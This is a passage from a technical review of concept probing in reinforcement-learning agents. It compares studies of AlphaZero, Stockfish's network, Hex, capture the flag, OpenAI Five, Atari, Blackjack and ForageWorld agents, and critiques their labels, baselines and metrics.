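McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input. This works when anyone who sees the input can determine the concept's value. It fails for a door behind the agent, which the input doesn't show, and for "the agent will step onto this square from the left", which depends on what the agent does next. Two agents looking at the same Sokoban board may take different routes.

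Bush and colleagues therefore extend the definition for the concepts they study:

$$C : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{G} \times \mathcal{H} \times \Theta \to \{\text{up}, \text{down}, \text{left}, \text{right}, \text{never}\}$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of boards, 𝒢 the set of squares, ℋ the set of possible histories of earlier boards in the episode, and Θ the set of possible network weights. The DRC agent's choices depend on its weights and, because it is recurrent, on the history.

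Suppose an agent pushes a box to its target by a long route early in training and later learns a shorter one. The labels along both routes change, although the board is the same. Labels also change within an episode. As soon as the agent steps onto a square, that square's label switches to the next visit, or to "never" if there won't be one.

If an agent has finished training and always takes its highest-ranked action in a deterministic game, the board and the agent's memory determine what happens next. In principle, then, some function of the board and memory gives the label, but nobody can write it in advance the way a programmer writes a test for whether a player has two bishops. The only way to find its value is to let the agent play. If the agent samples its actions from its policy, two runs from the same state can produce different labels, and even a perfect probe could only predict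 the odds.

Most of the concepts in McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, including threats of checkmate, follow from the position and the rules, whatever the player goes on to do, so researchers can share a function that labels them. Other concepts depend on the agent's behaviour, such as where AlphaZero will move its queen next or what a model-free agent will do. Labels for these can't be reused for another agent, which may help explain why studies of model-free agents have not built on one another as the chess studies have.

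### Which states to test on

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and used the same positions for every layer and every checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Any change in a probe's score between two checkpoints must therefore come from the network.

An agent's own episodes change as it learns. In an invented example, a probe correctly flags 80% of low-health states and correctly clears 90% of the rest. A weak agent might have low health 40% of the time and a strong one 5%.

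| Measure | Low health in 40% of states | Low health in 5% of states |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The probe is equally good in both columns, but its accuracy appears to improve while its macro F1 appears to collapse. (F1 combines the share of flagged states that are true cases with the share of true cases that are flagged, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.) Only the balanced set, with equal numbers of both answers, gives a constant score. McGrath and colleagues balanced their yes-or-no concepts. Bush and colleagues reported macro F1 because most Sokoban squares are labelled "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer.

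A fixed set of human play cannot supply labels that depend on the agent's behaviour, because it records what the human did next. Researchers have to generate new data with the agent at each checkpoint. Bush and colleagues did so every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training, running 1,500 episodes each time, about 75,000 in all. Replaying human episodes through a recurrent agent does not solve the problem, because the agent's memory would then record actions it might never have chosen, and its activations might not resemble those in its own play.

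The human games also have a drawback, because they may contain positions that AlphaZero would rarely reach. The scores therefore describe how the network represents human chess, which could differ from how it represents its own. McGrath and colleagues also split their data by position rather than by game, so two positions from one game could end up in the training and test sets. They drew about 160,000 positions for each graded concept, or 1.6 per game on average, which keeps the overlap small. Bush and colleagues avoided this overlap in Sokoban by training their probes on one set of levels and testing them on another.

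### Learning from search and learning from returns

Search affects the network through its training targets. AlphaZero's policy target for each position covers every legal move and, in McGrath and colleagues' version, is based on 800 simulations, whereas an actor-critic agent learns only about the move it made.

This difference supports two opposite predictions. Search results reflect consequences several moves ahead, so a network trained to imitate them may learn to represent those consequences. McGrath and colleagues make a similar argument when they suggest that AlphaZero's training led its network to look at least one move ahead. But AlphaZero can leave calculation to the search, whereas a model-free agent has to do all of its calculation inside the network. This suggests that a model-free network would do more look-ahead, at least in games that demand it. The DRC agent shows that model-free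 training can produce such representations, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since reverse-engineered much of how an agent of this design represents its future moves. Neither finding shows which kind of training produces more of them.

The published studies that come closest to a clean comparison of AlphaZero-style and model-free agents measure something other than concepts. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban, including MuZero, a DRC agent and an IMPALA agent, and trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions. Given only the current state and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan as an input raised this to 87%. Adding the hidden activations of the DRC and IMPALA agents improved predictions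 of their actions only moderately.

The result does not show that search makes a network's activations more informative, because the extra input differed in kind between the agents. For MuZero, it was the line of play its search had visited most, a list of states and actions from which the agent's intentions can be read directly. For the two model-free agents, it was a layer of activations, which had to be decoded. Chung and colleagues classed IMPALA as a non-planning agent, yet Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a residual network that they trained with the same algorithm for ten times as many steps. The amount of training or the network's architecture may matter as much as the algorithm.

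*Prism* (2026) studies model-free agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. It compares agents trained with PPO, with a deep Q-network and by imitating an existing Go program, and sorts each network's features into 64 clusters that serve as concepts. None of the three is an AlphaZero-style player. The Q-network received much less training than the PPO agent, so a difference between those two would be hard to attribute to the algorithm.

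Boige and colleagues come closest to holding everything but the training fixed. They compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, which learns only a value function and runs no tree search. On Connect Four and Hex, the two methods shared the same network body, the same amount of training data and the same number of updates. Value iteration sets the target for a position s by looking one move ahead:

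$$y(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) - \gamma V(f(s,a)) \right]$$

Here R is the reward for the move and f(s, a) is the position it leads to. The minus sign appears because V is that position's value for the opponent. Suppose three moves lead to positions worth 0.2, −0.6 and 0.5 to the opponent, with γ = 1 and no immediate reward. The target is the largest of −0.2, 0.6 and −0.5, which is 0.6. AlphaZero's value target for the same position is the final result of the game, so if the player blunders ten moves later and loses, the target is −1.

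Value iteration learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Hex, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. Boige and colleagues could measure this exactly because solvers exist for both games. In direct matches, scored from −1 to 1, value iteration lost narrowly to the 512-simulation AlphaZero at Connect Four (−0.09) and beat it at Hex (0.38), although it looked only one move ahead. Changing the training can therefore give the same network body a noticeably different value function. The experiment did not examine concepts, and two networks with different outputs may still share many intermediate representations.

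Value iteration, like TD-Gammon, is not fully model-free because it uses the rules to look one move ahead. A full comparison would add an actor-critic agent that never uses the rules this way. The added training time would be modest, since on Connect Four value iteration took about two hours on a single graphics card and AlphaZero took between three hours and two days, depending on the number of simulations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested an AlphaZero agent for concepts related to short-term and long-term planning in Hex, so that game already has concepts to probe for. With dense layers of 256 units, each probe would need only 256 weights per output.

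## Probing game engines with concepts experts had already written down

A probe needs a label for every position, and chess programmers were writing functions that produce such labels long before anyone probed a neural network. A traditional chess engine uses a hand-written evaluation function that adds up scores for features strong players care about. A program can compute each score for any position, so each one fits the definition of a concept.

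McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an open-source engine that chess writers had already compared with AlphaZero at length. The 93 are variants of only twelve terms and their total. The material term adds up piece values, and the mobility term depends on how many squares the pieces attack. The king safety term depends on the enemy pieces that attack squares near the king and the pawns that shelter it. Many terms have separate versions for White, Black and the difference between them, and for the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two.

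The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own in code. These describe narrower patterns, such as a knight that attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or a rook pinned to its own king. Eight depend on the game record as well as the position, because they indicate whether the human player's next move was a capture on a particular square.

In the version of the study published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues contrast this with a common alternative, defining a concept by collecting examples of it. They write that many standard chess concepts already exist inside engines as simplified functions that are easy to compute.

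### Probing AlphaZero layer by layer

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved checkpoints during training, and fitted a separate sparse probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. With 209 concepts and 20 layers plus the raw input, this required 4,389 probes per checkpoint. Each graded concept needed labels for 160,000 positions, so the whole set needed up to 33 million labels, which had to be generated by a program.

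For graded concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c_m$ is the concept's true value in test position m, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. Suppose four positions have true values of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the probe predicts 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

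Besides the raw-input and untrained-network baselines, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. These probes scored zero at every layer and checkpoint.

| Concept | Result in AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| One side's piece count | Readable from the raw input and from every layer |
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, after 64,000 or more training steps |
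| The side to move can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy, after a rise over the early layers |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, with a rise throughout the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Fairly low, with a peak at an early layer and a sharp fall afterwards |
| Stockfish 8's imbalance term, which rewards combinations such as two bishops | Peak at an early layer, then a sharp fall |
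| Number of own pawns on the same colour of square as the side's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

Captures are easier to decode from deeper layers partly because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to represent a bishop's attack on a queen on the far side of the board.

The sharp falls may occur because later layers discard the information once they have used it, or because they keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. McGrath and colleagues suggest that in either case these concepts are probably intermediate results used in later calculations. They add that researchers who examine only a network's last layer, for instance with a t-SNE map, could miss such concepts.

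### The order in which concepts appeared

For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. A second AlphaZero, trained from a different random start, developed its concepts in much the same way. These step counts depend on the training set-up. Opening knowledge appeared at about the same time as the concepts, and McGrath and colleagues say its onset would shift with how often AlphaZero updates the network that plays its practice games.

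They also examined which concepts best predict AlphaZero's value estimate at each stage, by fitting

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c} + b)$$

where **c** lists the concept values for a position and tanh squashes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight in **w** means that the value estimate changes a lot with that concept. The researchers first put only the differences in piece numbers into **c**. After 128,000 steps the weights came close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

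They then regressed AlphaZero's value estimate on six Stockfish terms instead. Material gained weight first, at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Space, which counts safe squares in the centre, came late and had little weight. The regression uses only AlphaZero's output and concept values that Stockfish computes from the board, so it shows what the value estimate varies with but not how the network arrives at it.

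Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He judged that the earliest checkpoint evaluated material only crudely, that the one at 64,000 steps handled king safety better than the one at 32,000, and that the last was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. This order, with material first and king safety later, agrees with the regression results.

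Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. To check, McGrath and colleagues had successive checkpoints play each other in 1,000 games starting from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The 64,000-step checkpoint was stronger than the 32,000-step one by an estimated 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The next doubling of training added 152 points in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The differences between the two types of opening are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

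### Where the labels and the network disagree

The concepts the probes predicted worst mostly concern pawns, and a few scored close to zero throughout. A board usually holds more pawns than other pieces, so a probe may need more activations to count them, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. The low scores therefore do not show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

Other low scores may come from the labels. Stockfish's threats term combines the attacks on the board with the programmers' judgement of how much each one matters. AlphaZero could represent the same attacks but weigh them differently, which would explain why the probes did better on narrower concepts such as a possible queen capture.

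To look for such disagreements, McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for an imminent capture, because Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's network has to do more of this work itself, so these errors reflect a difference between the two engines more than a failure of the probe.

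### When nobody has written the concepts down

Existing label functions limit the search to concepts people have already defined. Schut and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that earlier work on AlphaZero was largely restricted to existing human concepts.

Concepts may also be hard to hand-code in fuzzier domains. A program can check whether a rook is pinned, but nobody has a reliable function for determining whether a driver is being considerate or a robot is handling an object carefully. Probes for such concepts would need human judgements, which are slow to collect and often inconsistent.

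Expert commentary can supply labels for concept probes. Pálsson and Björnsson report in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) that Tomlin and colleagues (2022) used keywords from move-by-move commentary on Go games as labels. Linear probes detected these keyword concepts best in the later layers of a Go network, and simpler concepts defined by patterns of stones best in its earlier layers. But few of the environments in which model-free agents learn have experts who comment on individual moves.

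Chess also has a large stock of recorded positions, but probing doesn't require them. Hammersborg and Strümke showed this in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). They trained AlphaZero-style agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards, for which no database of games exists. To get positions, they had all the agents' checkpoints play one another, then collected 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without it. They probed for four concepts using McGrath and colleagues' method, with mixed results, since "in check" was only weakly detectable on the smaller board.

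### Hex concepts as patterns of cells

Hex players have catalogued useful patterns in strategy guides, and Lovering and colleagues turned nine of them into concepts. The simplest is the bridge, in which either of two empty cells would join two pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Six other patterns also concern whether pieces can connect to one another or to an edge of the board.

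The last two patterns mark cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever occupies it, and a captured cell effectively already belongs to one player.

The agent came from earlier work by Andy Jones, who had published his trained networks. Its network takes the 9×9 board as a flat list of numbers and passes it through eight dense layers of 512 units, so nothing in the design specifies which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for each cell and found that the agent had learned this in training. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board.

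They generated about 2,500 boards for each concept by placing a pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattering random enemy pieces around it. For the counterexamples, they moved the pattern's own pieces to random cells, so that a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. They also made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern is connected to the edges, and using it wins the game at once. In the long-term version, it only helps later in the game.

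For the control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. A rearranged board contains the same information but no meaningful Hex pattern. They trained a second probe on the activations from these boards and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's to get the concept's selectivity. This control exposed a weakness in the results for ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge. Probes detected ladders easily on both kinds of board, perhaps because ladders can occur in so few places.

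Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. The probes detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the last layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Short-term concepts may need information from the whole board and so more layers of computation, or they may be closer to the output because they determine the next move.

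Generated boards let researchers closely control what differs between the two classes, but many of them would never arise in a real game. McGrath and colleagues' positions from human games are realistic, but each concept in them is confounded with others that tend to occur alongside it.

### Search learned the Hex patterns before the network did

Besides decoding concepts, Lovering and colleagues tested whether the agent could use each one in play. For each of the seven connection patterns, they built 100 boards on which the opponent would win unless the agent gave the right reply. On a bridge board, the opponent plays into one of the two empty cells and the agent has to take the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win.

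The agent did worse with dead and captured cells, filling a cell that could not affect the outcome in about 25% of those tests. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move is not penalised once the game is decided. From one winning position, the agent took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. Filling a dead cell is therefore weak evidence that the agent fails to recognise it, although the probes also scored lower on these two concepts.

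The researchers ran the tests on the full agent and on its policy output without search. Performance improved about halfway through training, and the version with search improved first. Play also improved before probe accuracy did, counting a rise of 5% over the starting level as an improvement. They concluded that search discovers the concepts and that the network then learns them by imitating the search.

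The versions with and without search faced the same boards, so comparing them supports part of this conclusion by showing that search found the right moves earlier. The comparison does not show that search had a concept of a bridge, because a search can find the reply by trying out the next few moves. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that every one of these tests could be read as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain".

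Comparing play with probe accuracy is less reliable, because a 5% rise may not mean the same thing on the two scales. The study also does not test whether failing to represent a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board.

### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE to evaluate positions since version 12. The engine is neither AlphaZero-style nor model-free. It searches, but in a different way from AlphaZero, and its developers train the network on stored positions to output an evaluation without move probabilities. Results from Stockfish are therefore more relevant to the probing method than to the difference between the two kinds of agent.

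Version 14.1 still contained the hand-written evaluation function alongside the network, so one program supplied both the labels and the network to probe. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, sampled 100,000 positions and trained linear probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer. The probe score for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endgames known to be hard to win, was more than four times as high on the hidden layer as on the input, while the score for space hardly changed.

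The network's evaluations nevertheless differed from those of its predecessor, the hand-written function. The best linear combination of that function's terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The study also estimated each term's contribution to the explanation, averaged over all combinations of terms. King safety contributed 0.019 for the network and 0.086 for the hand-written function.

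In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the researchers found that the hand-written function often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen about to attack the king. The network evaluated those attacks more realistically. It seems to have learned its own version of king safety, which the expert's function describes poorly. A low probe score against an expert's label can therefore mean that the network has a better version of the concept.

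Stockfish's network also recognised threats such as forks without any search. McGrath and colleagues had attributed AlphaZero's look-ahead to its policy training, but Stockfish's network has no policy output, so training on an evaluation alone can be enough to learn to detect such threats.

### Whether a probe's score tracks a concept's importance

Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network of the chess engine Stockfish 15.1 six times, each time leaving out every training position that contained one particular concept. Each of these versions then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data, and the Elo points it lost measured the concept's importance.

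| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are 3 to 4 points, so the last loss, for a concept the researchers had made up to be irrelevant, is indistinguishable from zero. The changes in the network's judgement were also specific to the missing concept. The version trained without one-sided queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less, and the version trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop.

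They then probed the regular network for the same six concepts, using a linear probe, a decision-tree model and a small neural network. The linear probe's accuracy on a concept correlated with that concept's importance at 0.69. This is weak evidence that accuracy indicates importance, because with only six concepts a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair concept lowered the network's Elo rating by about twice as much.

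Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the handicapped network from its accuracy on the regular one raised the correlation to 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural network probe. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network instead gave 0.64 and 0.72, little different from no subtraction. The untrained baseline shows whether training made a concept easier to read, but not how much the concept helps the network play.

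Linear probes also failed a simpler test. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to squeeze a chess position into 32 numbers. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt position showed the queen more reliably. The 32 numbers therefore had to contain the information in a form the linear probe could not extract. The neural network probe detected the queen much better. AlphaZero's layers are far less compressed, so the problem may be milder there.

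Of the methods in these studies, withholding training data comes closest to testing whether a network uses a concept, but it is indirect and takes a lot of compute because each concept needs a new network. Deleting positions may also remove other useful knowledge. The method shows that learning about the bishop pair made the network stronger, but not that the trained network's evaluation depends on the activations a probe reads. Testing that requires editing those activations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran such a test on Leela Chess Zero in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and found that steering the network against safety-related concepts changed which moves it chose.

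## Probing model-free agents with labels taken from the simulator

Every simulated environment records where things are and what has happened to compute its next step. Researchers can read labels directly from that record, much as they took chess concepts from an engine's evaluation function. DeepMind did this with a model-free agent in 2018, three years before McGrath and colleagues published their study of AlphaZero, and two more studies followed in 2019. A shortage of labels therefore cannot be the whole reason researchers have probed model-free agents less.

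### Two hundred labels for capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. On randomly generated maps, two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Each agent receives the points it scores and an 84×84-pixel view from its own position. It has no model of the game, and its recurrent network has to remember what has gone out of view. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

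The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They answered each one from the game engine's state at five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 labels per situation. They trained a linear probe for each label on 4.5 million situations and tested it on episodes not used in training.

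Each probe's score is its AUCROC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the "yes" cases are. The probe for whether both flags lay dropped away from their bases scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on a weaker agent that had trained against copies of itself. The screen shows players some information about the flags, so part of the 91% may come from the display rather than the agent's memory.

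The design closely resembles that of the later AlphaZero study, with labels computed by a program, linear probes, several checkpoints and an untrained network as a control. Concepts also appeared in a consistent order. The agent's activations first encoded its own base, then the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about its teammate and about tagging opponents (the game's version of shooting them).

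Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that tracked a label, and counted a neuron if one threshold on its activation predicted the label correctly in more than 97% of 450,000 steps. The full agent had four such neurons, including one for "my teammate is holding the flag", and the weaker agent had two. The 97% cut-off is easy to pass when a label is rarely true. For example, if a teammate held the flag in under 3% of steps, always answering "no" would pass.

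The work was prominent, and *Science* published it in 2019 (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind website). But outsiders had no weights to probe, and to repeat the training they would have had to run 1,920 game processes in parallel for a population of 30 agents, each trained on two billion steps.

### Future events in Dota 2

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) cited the capture-the-flag probes as earlier work on the current state of a game, and tried to decode the future instead. OpenAI Five controls each of its five characters with a recurrent network. Training adjusted these networks by looking back over only 2.1 seconds of play at a time, although a game of Dota 2 lasts about 40 minutes. The researchers suspected that the recurrent state held the agent's longer-term plans.

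Their labels were events such as the destruction of a tower or a character's arrival in some region of the map. For each step t they computed

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks with distance from it. At about 7.5 steps per second, a tower that will fall in 30 seconds has a label of about 0.78, and one that will fall in 90 seconds has a label of about 0.47.

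The training system delivered games in 34-second slices, so the label for an event after the end of a slice was not yet available. Raiman and colleagues instead used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, just as A3C uses its critic's estimate in place of rewards it has not yet received.

The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best about 10,000 versions into training, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last of 56,000 versions. They conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, OG, the decoder predicted an attack on the central towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In another game, it stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy came to defend it.

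These results are good evidence that the recurrent state contains information about what will happen, but weaker evidence of a plan. A team that is winning and standing near a damaged tower will probably destroy it, and a decoder trained on the agent's observations might predict that just as early, but Raiman and colleagues did not train one. Their decoders were also small non-linear networks, which could do some of the forecasting themselves. The decoders' success with enemy objectives is another reason to doubt that they show a plan, since an agent can predict its opponents' attacks but does not plan them.

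Lack of access also ended this line of work. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months. The public could play against it for four days in April 2019, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but the players had no access to its activations.

### Labels from the memory of Atari games

Atari games avoid both obstacles, since running the games and training agents on them take little compute. The Atari 2600 console had 128 bytes of working memory, in which each game stored its positions, scores and clocks. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' code to identify 308 variables stored in these bytes across 22 games, including the coordinates of the ball in Breakout, the positions of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, and the number of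 the current room in Montezuma's Revenge. Their public software returns the values of these variables as labels with every frame.

They built the labels mainly to compare ways of training an image encoder without rewards, but in an appendix they also probed agents trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Each probe predicted a variable's exact value from 256 possibilities. The scores below are F1 averaged over each game's variables.

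| Game | Agent's average game score | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Training made the variables harder for the probes to read in every game except Tennis and Asteroids. The probes did better on the PPO agent than on the untrained network in Tennis, a game the agent usually lost, and equally well on both in Asteroids. In Pong, the agent scored 21, the highest possible score, so it must have been responding to the ball, yet the probes could read almost nothing from its features.

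The form of the labels may explain much of this. To return the ball, a Pong player needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and a network can represent that without representing the ball's exact height. A probe that must pick one of 256 values is also marked wrong when it misses by a single pixel. An untrained convolutional network passes on a scrambled copy of the whole image, including details a trained agent has no reason to keep. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need checking on other policies and models. A label such as "the ball is above the paddle" would be a fairer test and can be computed from the same memory bytes.

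Other studies did use the labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, 2023) applied the same probing procedure to 20 of the games. But it evaluated encoders trained without rewards, as Anand and colleagues did in the main part of their work, and did not follow up their appendix on agents.

### Neurons described by logical formulas

Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained probe with a search for a formula that describes each neuron. They trained one deep Q-network on the card game Blackjack and another on Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a three-engine spacecraft. They also trained a PPO agent on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. They ran 10,000 sampled states through each network and recorded the states in which each neuron in the second hidden layer was active, meaning above zero.

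The basic concepts are ranges or values of the input variables, such as "the player's cards total 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground". The search combines them with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the ten best formulas at each stage, and stops at five concepts per formula. It scores a formula by the Jaccard similarity between the set of states A in which the neuron is active and the set C in which the formula is true:

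$$J = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Suppose a neuron is active in 400 states, a formula is true in 450, and both hold in 350. At least one holds in 500 states, so J is 350/500 = 0.70.

The five neurons that Jiang and colleagues list for Blackjack score between 0.60 and 0.92. The last column compares each neuron's weights on the network's two outputs, the values of sticking and hitting (drawing another card).

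| Neuron | Formula | Jaccard similarity | Activity favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | Sticking |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | Hitting |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | Sticking |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | Hitting |
| 60 | Player has 20 and no usable ace, or has 21 against a dealer's 10 | 0.60 | Sticking |

The weights agree with ordinary Blackjack advice, which is to stick on a high total and to draw when the dealer's card is strong.

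Jiang and colleagues did not run the same search on the input, but the table suggests that an input baseline would have matched or beaten the neurons on three of the concepts. The Blackjack network receives three numbers: the player's total, the dealer's card, and whether the player has a usable ace. A single threshold on the player's total reproduces the formula for neuron 28 exactly, and a threshold on the dealer's card reproduces the one for neuron 17. The formula for neuron 13 is nearly a threshold as well, because the only lower totals a player can hold are 4 and 5. Only the formulas for neurons 6 and 60 need more than one threshold, so only they could show that the network had combined or reshaped its inputs.

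Neuron 6 may also score highly because its formula is true for most hands. If the formula were true in 85% of the sampled states, a neuron active in every state would score 0.85 without distinguishing between states. Comparing each score with that of the best formula for an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from training.

Jiang and colleagues tested the formulas by changing the input so that a formula became false. In blackjack, with a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 was active and the network chose to stick. When they changed the total to 14, the neuron switched off and the network chose to hit. In Lunar Lander, they moved the craft from right of centre to left of centre, which switched off neuron 5 and changed the action from firing the left engine to firing the main engine.

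The neurons behaved as their formulas predicted, which supports the formulas as descriptions. The changes in action are little evidence about the neurons, because any competent player would hit on 14, and a new input also alters every other neuron. To show that neuron 28 affects the choice, a researcher would have to change that neuron while keeping the cards the same.

### Position in a foraging world

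In Blackjack, the input contains every fact that the formulas mention. An agent that sees only part of its world is a more demanding subject for probing. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid in which an agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward rises with the number of needs it keeps above the halfway mark. The layout changes with every episode. The agents learned with PPO and had a recurrent layer of 512 units.

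The study combined behavioural and neural analysis. For the behavioural part, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the agent's choice, 50 steps before each meal, of which food patch to revisit. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently and patches where it had seen more cows (its food), and avoided those where it had met predators. Like the regression of AlphaZero's value estimate on chess concepts, this model does not show what the network represents.

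Linear decoders trained on the agent's recurrent state could predict its position relative to the starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, even in arenas the agent had never seen. They could not do this for positions relative to the agent's own orientation.

The abstract of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* attributes the planning-like behaviour "purely" to emergent dynamics. The decoding result does not fit that description well, because the agents were trained to predict the label. They had an extra output for their current position, and a loss term penalised its errors against the true position from the simulator. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this term, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. Reward alone therefore did not produce a linearly readable record of position, although knowing its position would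 have helped the agent.

The ability to decode future positions might reflect planning, since the extra term trained only the current position, but it might also arise because the current position helps to predict later ones. An agent near the edge of the arena can only move inwards, and these agents regularly returned to their starting point. The chance baseline used the average displacement over time and did not account for the agent's location. A decoder given the true current position would have been a stricter control.

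### Other cars on the road

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probes three driving policies. Two learned by imitating recorded traffic, so they fall outside the comparison between AlphaZero-style and model-free agents. The third learned with PPO through self-play in a simulator, on up to 10,000 scenes taken from real roads. It is model-free because it doesn't use a model of the traffic to plan.

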